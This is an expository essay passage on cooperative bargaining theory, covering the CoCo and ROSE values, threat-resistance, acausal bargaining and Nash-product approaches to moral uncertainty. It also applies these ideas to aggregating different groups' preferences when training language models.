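Diffractor extends the CoCo value to parties who can't pay each other. The extension treats the exchange rates between their utilities at a Pareto optimal point as prices in an imaginary currency. We convert everyone's utilities into that currency and compute the CoCo value. The point is a solution if nobody owes a payment.

In the original 10-unit problem, Bob's utility was the square root of his units. At the even split, one unit of his utility trades for 4.47 units of Alice's, so his gain is worth 10 in her units, while hers is worth 5. Equalizing the gains would require Bob to transfer 2.5 units of utility to Alice, measured in her units, but they have no way to transfer utility at that rate. At the Nash solution, the rate is 3.65, both gains are worth 6.67, and no transfer is needed. In pure bargaining problems, where the parties get fixed fallback utilities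 unless they agree, this method always gives the Nash solution.

Harsanyi had reached the same solution in 1963 by extending Nash's theory to many parties without a fixed disagreement point. In his construction, every possible coalition plans how it would act against everyone outside it, maximising its members' total utility minus the outsiders' total at the common exchange rates. The members of each coalition then divide the gains by the Nash solution. Diffractor proved that the two constructions are equivalent. Harsanyi remarked that games with more than two parties can have several such solutions, but Diffractor could not find a published example.

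*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) connects the CoCo idea to Nash's more directly. It splits bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts and states an axiom about the split. The Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies this axiom. This is another justification for the Nash product that does not include independence of irrelevant alternatives among its axioms.

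### Should the power to harm earn anything?

The CoCo value has the same weakness as the 7–3 split. In an example from Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a player gains an option that she doesn't care about and that her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The CoCo value lets her demand $500 for not using it. If players expect to divide gains this way, they have a reason to develop more harmful threats, even if nobody ever carries them out.

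One commenter wasn't convinced that this is a defect. The commenter argued that our discomfort comes partly from empathy, which already belongs in the utility functions, and partly from morality, which reflects agreements we have already reached. In this view, thinking about threats feels like abandoning those agreements, but that doesn't make the CoCo value the wrong ideal. This is a fair reply if the question is what ruthless bargainers would accept, but it's less helpful for choosing a rule for AI systems to follow, because the rule will affect which weapons are worth building.

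Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five conditions, and Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that a player never loses by gaining an extra action. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel will do well, since any sensible opponent will get out of the way. We may accept giving way to a driver who truly cannot steer without wanting to reward one who can. If the driver gains the ability to steer, the opponent can reasonably ask them to swerve some of the time, so the extra action can leave the driver worse off.

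Diffractor's first repair was to allow only fallbacks that both sides would want to carry out. The parties would first agree on a correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of play, possibly guided by a shared random signal, where neither would gain by deviating. They would then split the remaining surplus equally. But there may be many such fallbacks. The hot-dog game has at least three: both sellers at the beach, only Alice there, or only Bob there. Splitting the surplus equally from these gives Alice 150, 200 and 125 respectively.

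Another commenter doubted that a threat is empty just because its maker would regret carrying it out. For an updateless agent, like Garrabrant's married couple, driving straight may be the best policy overall if it makes other drivers swerve. A driver would then commit to an unfair threat for the same reason that the couple kept to a fair agreement.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines that a coin decides which player moves first. The first player picks a strategy and pays the other just enough to reply in the way that maximises their joint total, when the other would otherwise reply selfishly. The second player can then propose the best joint plan, guarantee the first player the same payoff as before and keep the rest. For two players who can pay each other, Alice's ROSE value is

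½M + ½(S_A − S_B)

M is the largest total payoff Alice and Bob can achieve. For each of Alice's strategies, we take the largest total that Bob's reply could produce and subtract the most Bob could get for himself by replying to that strategy. S_A is the largest such difference over all her strategies, and S_B is the same quantity with the players swapped. Bob's value is ½M + ½(S_B − S_A).

In the hot-dog game, if Alice moves first, she takes the beach. The best total is then 250 and Bob can get 50 for himself, so S_A is 200. If Bob moves first, he takes the beach. The best total is then 200 and Alice can get 100 for herself, so S_B is 100. The ROSE value is therefore 175 for Alice and 75 for Bob, and she pays him only 25. Bob gets less than under the CoCo value because his fallback in that calculation, joining Alice at the beach, was a kind of threat. It would reduce her earnings by 100 without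 increasing his, since he earns 50 wherever he goes when she is at the beach.

Now suppose Alice has a button that destroys 1,000 of Bob's utility whatever he does, without reducing her own. Under the CoCo value, pressing it in the competitive part raises half the difference between their payoffs by 500, so she gets 500 more. Under the ROSE value, she gains nothing from the button. Pressing it lowers both the best total and Bob's best selfish payoff by 1,000, so the difference between these two amounts stays the same. S_B and M don't change either, because Alice has no selfish reason to press the button and a joint plan wouldn't include pressing it.

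The ROSE value also has a version for bargaining without payments. In Nash's solution, the parties' gains over the fallback are equal at the local exchange rate. At a ROSE point, the amounts they give up are equal instead, measured from the best outcome each could get without pushing the other below the fallback. In the original 10-unit problem, this gives Alice 5.56 units and Bob 4.44, which is better for Bob than the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The fallback matters only if it limits what someone can ask for. In the example at the start of this section, nobody can get more than 10 units with or without Alice's threat, so the split stays at 5 each.

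But if a deal could also require Bob to pay Alice out of his own pocket, her threat would gain her 2 units again. He would give up all 10 units and pay up to another 5 to avoid the breakdown, so the threat raises the most she can ask for. The protection against Alice's button doesn't apply here because Bob suffers the harm only if he refuses the deal. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats like this one still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value, though the gain depends on how much the threatener can extract, not on how much pain the threat would cause. Ruling out such threats completely is hard because a threat to act badly unless paid can look the same as an offer to act well for a payment.

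One commenter's example shows how the ROSE value, which resists threats, can also deny someone a fair price. Bob has baked bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him one cent, because he has no other use for the bread. If they bargain before he buys $1 worth of ingredients, she pays $1.01. Bob therefore covers his costs only if he negotiates before buying the ingredients, and even then he makes only one cent of profit.

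A single bargaining problem can have three ROSE points, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over that choice, with each round narrowing the dispute, but has not proved that this works. There is also no proof that games without payments always have a ROSE point. Diffractor proved that when one player's only possible action is to pay the other, ROSE is the only threat-resistant rule that meets a few basic conditions. For two players with a full range of actions, the best available proof needs conditions that Diffractor doesn't find obvious.

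### Bargaining without contact

In acausal bargaining, agents reach a compromise with others they can't contact or affect by reasoning about what those others would choose. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy would gain by betraying the other if the other's choice were fixed, but its own choice is strong evidence of what the other will do, so a copy that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too.

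In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld applied this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but have different goals. If the returns to pursuing any one goal diminish, all these agents would do better by each spending some effort on the others' goals. An agent that does so gains evidence that similar agents are doing the same. Treutlein calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds and models it as a bargaining problem.

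The agents need to choose the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein proves that when utilities from different places add up and the trade-offs are smooth, the result is Pareto optimal only if all agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. If they use different weights, they miss some mutually beneficial trades.

According to Treutlein, Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than if they had not cooperated. In his example, one party can give the other 3 units of utility by giving up 1 of its own, while the other has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities already have equal variance, so the rule requires the first party to make the sacrifice, and a party that expects this has no reason to take part.

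Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, mainly because he sees it as a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on without communicating because it stands out. It is simple, and several sets of axioms and models of haggling lead to it. He also thinks it handles shared goals better than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If three parties are dividing a surplus and two of them have the same utility function, the Nash solution gives two thirds of the surplus to their shared goal, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it half.

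As further support, Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches consistently found over ten times as many papers linking models of haggling to the Nash solution as to its rival. He concedes that Nash's fame and early publication may explain some of the gap. The paper count is also weak evidence about what distant minds would find obvious, because economists on Earth have all read Nash's paper. Treutlein also proves that the Nash solution is an equilibrium for agents who treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices. But so is every outcome that everyone prefers to acting alone, so the result doesn't favour Nash's rule over its rivals.

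### What counts as no deal?

The Nash solution also needs a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, and it isn't clear what that would be when the parties cannot negotiate. The natural candidate is the outcome in which everyone pursues only their own goals. Treutlein shows why this can fail with three parties. Acting alone, they get utilities of 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the first two do. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and the third gets only 5. No feasible outcome gives the three at least 8, 8 and 15. Any agreement that gives the third party at least 15 will therefore give the other two a reason to leave and cooperate only with each other.

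Treutlein suggests setting each party's fallback at the best it could get if the others, without making threats, formed whatever coalitions were worst for it. That would lower the third party's fallback from 15 to 5. He argues that threats seem even less relevant here than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody can coerce anyone.

Critch has proposed that the missing reference point could come from boundaries between agents, such as a person's skin or a country's border. The fallback would then be what each party gets if everyone respects everyone else's boundaries. If the breakdown that Alice threatens would damage something within Bob's boundary, it can't count as the fallback, and they go back to splitting the 10 units equally. This rule matches the ordinary distinction between refusing to trade with someone and attacking them. The rule helps less when the parties dispute where the boundary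 lies. The beach belongs to neither hot-dog seller, so boundaries alone can't settle whether Bob may crowd Alice there.

### Two fair agents and no deal

Even if the parties agree on the fallback and make no threats, they may disagree about what is fair. In the original 10-unit problem, suppose Alice follows the Nash solution and demands 6.67 units, while Bob follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands 3.82. Their demands total 10.49 units, so if neither gives way, they lose all 10 units over a difference of about half a unit.

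*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Julian Stastny and colleagues, reported this kind of failure in learning agents. Researchers had mostly tested cooperative learning methods in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games with several cooperative outcomes, agents trained with these methods could settle on incompatible norms and fail to cooperate. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated more, but an agent that readily adopts its partner's norm is easier to exploit. The experiments used small trained agents, so they show how this failure can happen but not how often it would happen with today's AI agents.

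Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, proposed a way to limit both kinds of loss. Suppose Bob thinks a 50/50 split is fair and Alice offers him 40%. Always accepting such offers would reward Alice for being greedy, while always refusing them would destroy the whole gain even when the two honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky advises Bob to accept with a probability just under 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than 50% (5/6 of 60%), so she would do better by offering an even split. Bob still expects about 33% (5/6 of 40%).

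Smaller disagreements make deals fail less often. When Alice demands 6.67 units and Bob thinks she should get 6.18, he can accept with a probability just under 0.927. The deal then fails only about 7% of the time, and Alice still gains nothing by asking for more than Bob considers fair. Diffractor derives the ROSE value from a similar idea, in which each player blocks the other from getting more than the first considers fair, and the two then split what they would gain by avoiding the resulting conflict.

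Bob can use the same method against the threat that earned Alice 7 units, but he loses more by doing so. If he accepts her demand with a probability just under 3/4, she expects slightly less than the 5 units she would get from an even split. He expects only about 1, compared with 3 if he gives in. He benefits only if Alice knows his policy beforehand and drops the threat. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal depends on communication or repeated dealings, because someone who doesn't know that greed will be punished has no reason to avoid it.

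## Can the Nash solution settle conflicts between moral theories, or between the users of a language model?

Philosophers have used bargaining to work out how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, even though a theory, unlike the bargainers discussed so far, can't refuse a deal. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop an idea that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that a majority can't ignore everyone else.

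Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already developed a version that uses bargaining instead of voting. They assume that each theory has a VNM scale for an act's choiceworthiness, meaning how good the act is. The person then maximises the weighted Nash product, with their credences in the theories as the exponents.

### Splitting a donation

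Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with 0.6 credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. To keep the numbers simple, suppose each theory values only gifts to its own cause, in proportion to their size, and both score 0 at the disagreement point. If health gets a fraction x of the money, the product is

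x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

This is largest at x = 0.6, so the donor splits the money 60/40.

The main rival rule maximises expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average of an act's scores under the theories. If a full donation to the favoured cause counts equally under both theories, the average is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), and health gets everything. If it counts twice as much under the second theory, future generations get everything. The Nash split stays at 60/40 because it doesn't depend on how the theories' units compare. It also doesn't depend on how finely the donor distinguishes theories. If the 0.6 is divided equally between two almost identical health theories, their exponents still add up to 0.6. A donor who followed the most probable theory would switch to future generations, because the second theory's 0.4 would then be the largest credence.

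The split does depend on each theory's attitude to risk. If the health theory's score is the square root of x, health's share falls to 3/7, or about 43%, for the same reason that Bob got less than Alice in the opening example. Lloyd sees no reason why a cause should get less money because its theory is risk-averse. This seems right. A risk-averse person settles for less because the talks might fail, and there are no talks here.

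The Nash rule also rates a 60/40 split of the money and a lottery with a 60% chance of giving it all to health as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule because they doubt that donors who want to split their money would be just as happy with the lottery, though Lloyd is less sure.

### What is the fallback for a moral theory?

Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several possible disagreement points and don't choose one. One is each theory's lowest score among the available options. Another is the expected result of a lottery that picks one theory to obey, where each theory's chance of being picked equals the credence in it. A third kind is independent of the options' scores, such as doing nothing.

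The choice of fallback can change the split. Suppose that, according to each theory, a gift to the other theory's cause does a fifth as much good as a gift to its own. The split is still 60/40 if the fallback is each theory's lowest score, but health gets 65% if the fallback is that nobody donates.

The fallback also affects how well the Nash rule resists fanaticism, a standard objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, so under that approach even a tiny credence that they can suffer might oblige someone to spend nearly everything on them. Under the Nash rule, multiplying one theory's scores by a million changes nothing. But suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another. On the first theory's scale, following the second theory is 1 unit worse than following the first, and the fallback is 100 units worse still. On the second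 theory's scale, the fallback is exactly as bad as following the first theory. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the person should then follow the second theory, despite having only 1% credence in it.

Expected choiceworthiness has a version that also needs no common unit, because it first rescales every theory's scores to have the same spread. An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how similar the two approaches are. A grant-maker divides his credence, let us say equally, between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans:

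| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose we rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 and use the lowest scores as the Nash fallback. Without the rat research, both approaches choose disease eradication. Adding the rat research switches both to cash transfers, although neither theory favours the rat research. We can avoid this in both approaches by calculating the range or the fallback from the Pareto optimal proposals alone.

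In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash approach was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open whether the Nash approach or the rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness is better.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a more principled fallback. They treat each theory as owning a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's credence in it. If the theories reach no bargain, each theory's share goes to the cause it ranks highest. With this fallback, the donor splits the money 60/40 even if one theory is averse to risk.

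The Nash product matters when there are gains from trade between the theories. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Splitting the money equally between a fertility charity and a contraception charity achieves nothing by either theory's standards. On each theory, malaria nets score 3 and the best charity scores 10, so the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

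For choices that can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of money. The authors disagree about whether leaving such a choice to chance is acceptable, so they also offer a version in which the person takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select.

Lloyd's own property-rights theory starts from the same shares and lets the theories trade, but it replaces the Nash product with a rule that also works for theories that violate the VNM axioms. In both accounts, the 60/40 split comes from the assumption about ownership. This makes the split more robust, but anyone who doubts that credence should translate into property will find little reason in either account to accept it.

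### How much to bargain over at once

The Nash solution also depends on how many decisions are bargained over together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories.

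Garrabrant has a similar example about one person's conflicting goals. Part of you wants to do important work and has a weight of 2/3, and part of you wants to play video games and has a weight of 1/3. There are five equally likely worlds, in which working full-time would do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of good. If the two parts bargain separately in each world, you work two thirds of the time in every world. This gives a total of 10 units of good and 1.67 units of play across the five worlds. If they make one bargain over all the worlds, you play in the first two and work in the other three, which gives 12 units of good and 2 of play.

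The larger bargain helps both sides, but it makes your behaviour depend on how likely you thought the other worlds were. If you had given the fifth world a probability of 60% and the others 10% each, you would play all the time in the third world instead of working all the time.

You also have to decide who the parties are. Garrabrant suspects that the part of you that wants to play cares only about playing in the world you are actually in. If we split that part into five parties, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 each, you work 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in the five worlds. That gives 10 units of good and 2.28 of play.

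Nobody can bargain over every decision they might ever face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the limits of any smaller bargain are arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should include all the plans a person is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions together, so she should. This limit is sensible for a human, but oddly, it could require two agents with the same credences and options to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

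### Nash voting is something else

Ecoffet and Lehman brought moral uncertainty into machine learning with *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which tested voting methods in simulated trolley problems. In the method they call Nash voting, an agent for each moral theory learns how to use its votes against the others. The natural end point of this voting game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Nash voting differs from the Nash bargaining solution because it doesn't maximise a product of gains.

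Nash voting did badly in two ways. In the classic trolley problem, where the choice is whether to divert a trolley from a group of people towards one person, its decision didn't depend on how many people were in the group. It became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agents faced two trolley problems in a row. In a problem with three options, utilitarianism favoured pushing a large man, deontology favoured doing nothing, and flipping a switch was the compromise. Nash voting almost never chose the switch unless the agents had trained against unknown opponents, and that training was sometimes unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman trace part of the failure to tactical voting. Their alternative, variance voting, gives the theories' scores equal variance and calculates the votes from them, rather than letting the agents choose their votes. It responded to the stakes and chose the compromise.

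The Nash bargaining solution would share only one of these faults. When there are two options and the fallback is each theory's lowest score, the solution is a coin toss weighted by the credences, however many people are on the track. But it does find compromises. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two theories give three options scores of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the Nash solution is the middle option for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

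Much of the work on language models with "Nash" in its title is also about equilibrium. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate equilibria among models that run social media accounts and choose which groups' opinions to reflect. They find equilibria in which every model ignores some of the groups. By contrast, the Nash bargaining solution gives every group some gain if there is an option that would benefit them all.

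### Training a model on many people's preferences

Developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They fit a reward function that predicts the choices and then adjust the model to produce answers with high rewards. If 60% of users want one kind of answer and 40% want the opposite, maximising the average reward can give everyone the first kind, just as health got the whole donation. The alternative is to fit a separate reward function for each group and maximise

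w₁ log(R₁ − d₁) + w₂ log(R₂ − d₂) + …

Here R is a group's expected reward, d is its reward at the fallback and w is its weight. This quantity, called Nash welfare, is the logarithm of the weighted Nash product. In 2024, Zhong and co-authors analysed this objective, the sum, and a rule that puts the worst-off party first. They proved bounds on how much preference data each would need.

Other methods borrow the idea of bargaining without the formula. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, prompt a model to answer as four survey-based personas from a country. They average the answers, then look for a small adjustment to the average that no persona strongly opposes. They cite Nash but score the adjustments with a sum in which losses count more than gains. On moral dilemmas from 20 countries, the method reduced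 the gap between the models' answers and human preferences by 10 to 24% for six models and by 3% for a seventh. Most of the improvement came from the panel of personas and from pooling earlier decisions for the same country, so the results are weak evidence that the step resembling bargaining helps.

### A Nash solution that nobody computes

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that the weighted Nash solution can arise without anyone maximising a product. They study a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a selection of its own outputs. For each selection, the model generates K candidates and one is kept, using group 1's reward function with probability q and group 2's otherwise. A candidate's chance of being kept is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward under the function used. The model then learns to imitate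 the kept outputs. Earlier work had found that with only one reward function, this process collapses onto a narrow set of outputs.

Suppose each group's favourite outputs form a separate region and score badly with the other group. Group 1's reward is used in a fraction q of the selections, and in those the selected output almost always comes from group 1's region. After retraining, about a fraction q of the model's outputs therefore come from that region.

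Falahati and colleagues interpret this as bargaining in which each group's fallback is the reward it would get if the model served only the other group. If a is the share of outputs from region 1, the two groups' gains are proportional to a and 1 − a. The weighted Nash product is therefore proportional to a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q), which is largest at a = q. This problem has the same form as the donation problem, with q in place of the credence.

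The proof assumes bounded rewards, a very large number of candidates, perfect imitation, and two regions that don't overlap and that the model can already reach. Outputs outside both regions must lose probability in every round. The exact result also requires each group's reward to be constant within each region, and the gap in reward between the regions to grow without limit. Finite gaps give bounds instead. At q = 0.6, region 1 ends up with between 58% and 63% of the outputs if both groups' rewards differ by 3 between the regions, and between 37% and 95% if they differ by only 1.

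A more important limitation is that the result compares only mixtures of the two regions, so the process finds the Nash solution only if there is no good compromise outside them. Suppose each group gives its favourite answers a reward of 10 and the other group's favourites 0, while both give a compromise answer 7. At q = 0.6, the process leads to expected rewards of about 6 and 4. The weighted Nash solution over all the answers would choose the compromise. But an answer with a reward of 10 is about 20 times as likely to be selected as one with 7, so each round cuts the compromise's probability by about 90%.

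In a simple two-dimensional simulation, the final shares closely followed q. A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, was less encouraging. Each reward function favoured one class. With equal weights, the outputs stayed varied, with an entropy of 1.098 across classes. With weights of 30% and 70%, the entropy was only 0.036, almost as low as the 0.032 with a single reward function. An entropy that low means that more than 99% of the images belong to one class, while the exact result predicts 70%, so the group with 30% of the weight got almost nothing.

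In one of the two language-model tests, a small GPT-2 model trained on two preferences about length kept producing a wider range of lengths when the preferred lengths were further apart. In the other, the researchers retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. It stayed competitive on both, and about 60% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 47–49% when selection used only one reward. These tests support the claim that using several rewards preserves variety, but because both used equal weights, they can't show whether a minority gets its proper share.

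### Rewards, zero points and honest answers

A developer who wants to maximise Nash welfare directly needs rewards whose averages are meaningful. Choices between pairs of answers determine a reward function only up to an added constant, and in the usual model its unit depends on how consistently people choose. Adding rewards across groups would therefore give less weight to a group that chooses less consistently. Multiplying them avoids this, but requires each group to be indifferent between lotteries over answers with the same expected reward. Choices between two fixed answers don't show whether a group meets this condition.

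The zero point could be the group's average reward from a reference model, such as the model before this training. The unknown constant then cancels out, but the reference model's biases affect the result. Suppose two groups' rewards can add up to at most 100, and the reference model gives them 60 and 20. With equal weights, the Nash solution gives them 70 and 30. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers resemble those of people in Western, rich and democratic countries more than those of other populations, so using a reference model as the zero point would tend to protect an existing advantage. Falahati and colleagues' fallback would give each group 50 if the model could serve either group exclusively.

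Someone must also choose each group's weight. If the weights are proportional to population, splitting a group into two similar halves doesn't change the result, as with the two health theories. If every group gets the same weight, the result depends on how the developer divides users into groups.

Finally, groups may misreport their preferences. In the compromise example, suppose the group with 60% of the weight claims that the compromise is worth 4 to it instead of 7. The Nash solution then gives that group its favourite answer a third of the time and the compromise otherwise. Its true expected reward rises from 7 to 8, while the other group's falls from 7 to 4.67. The problem remains if the system collects choices instead of stated values, because people who know how it will use their choices can choose strategically.
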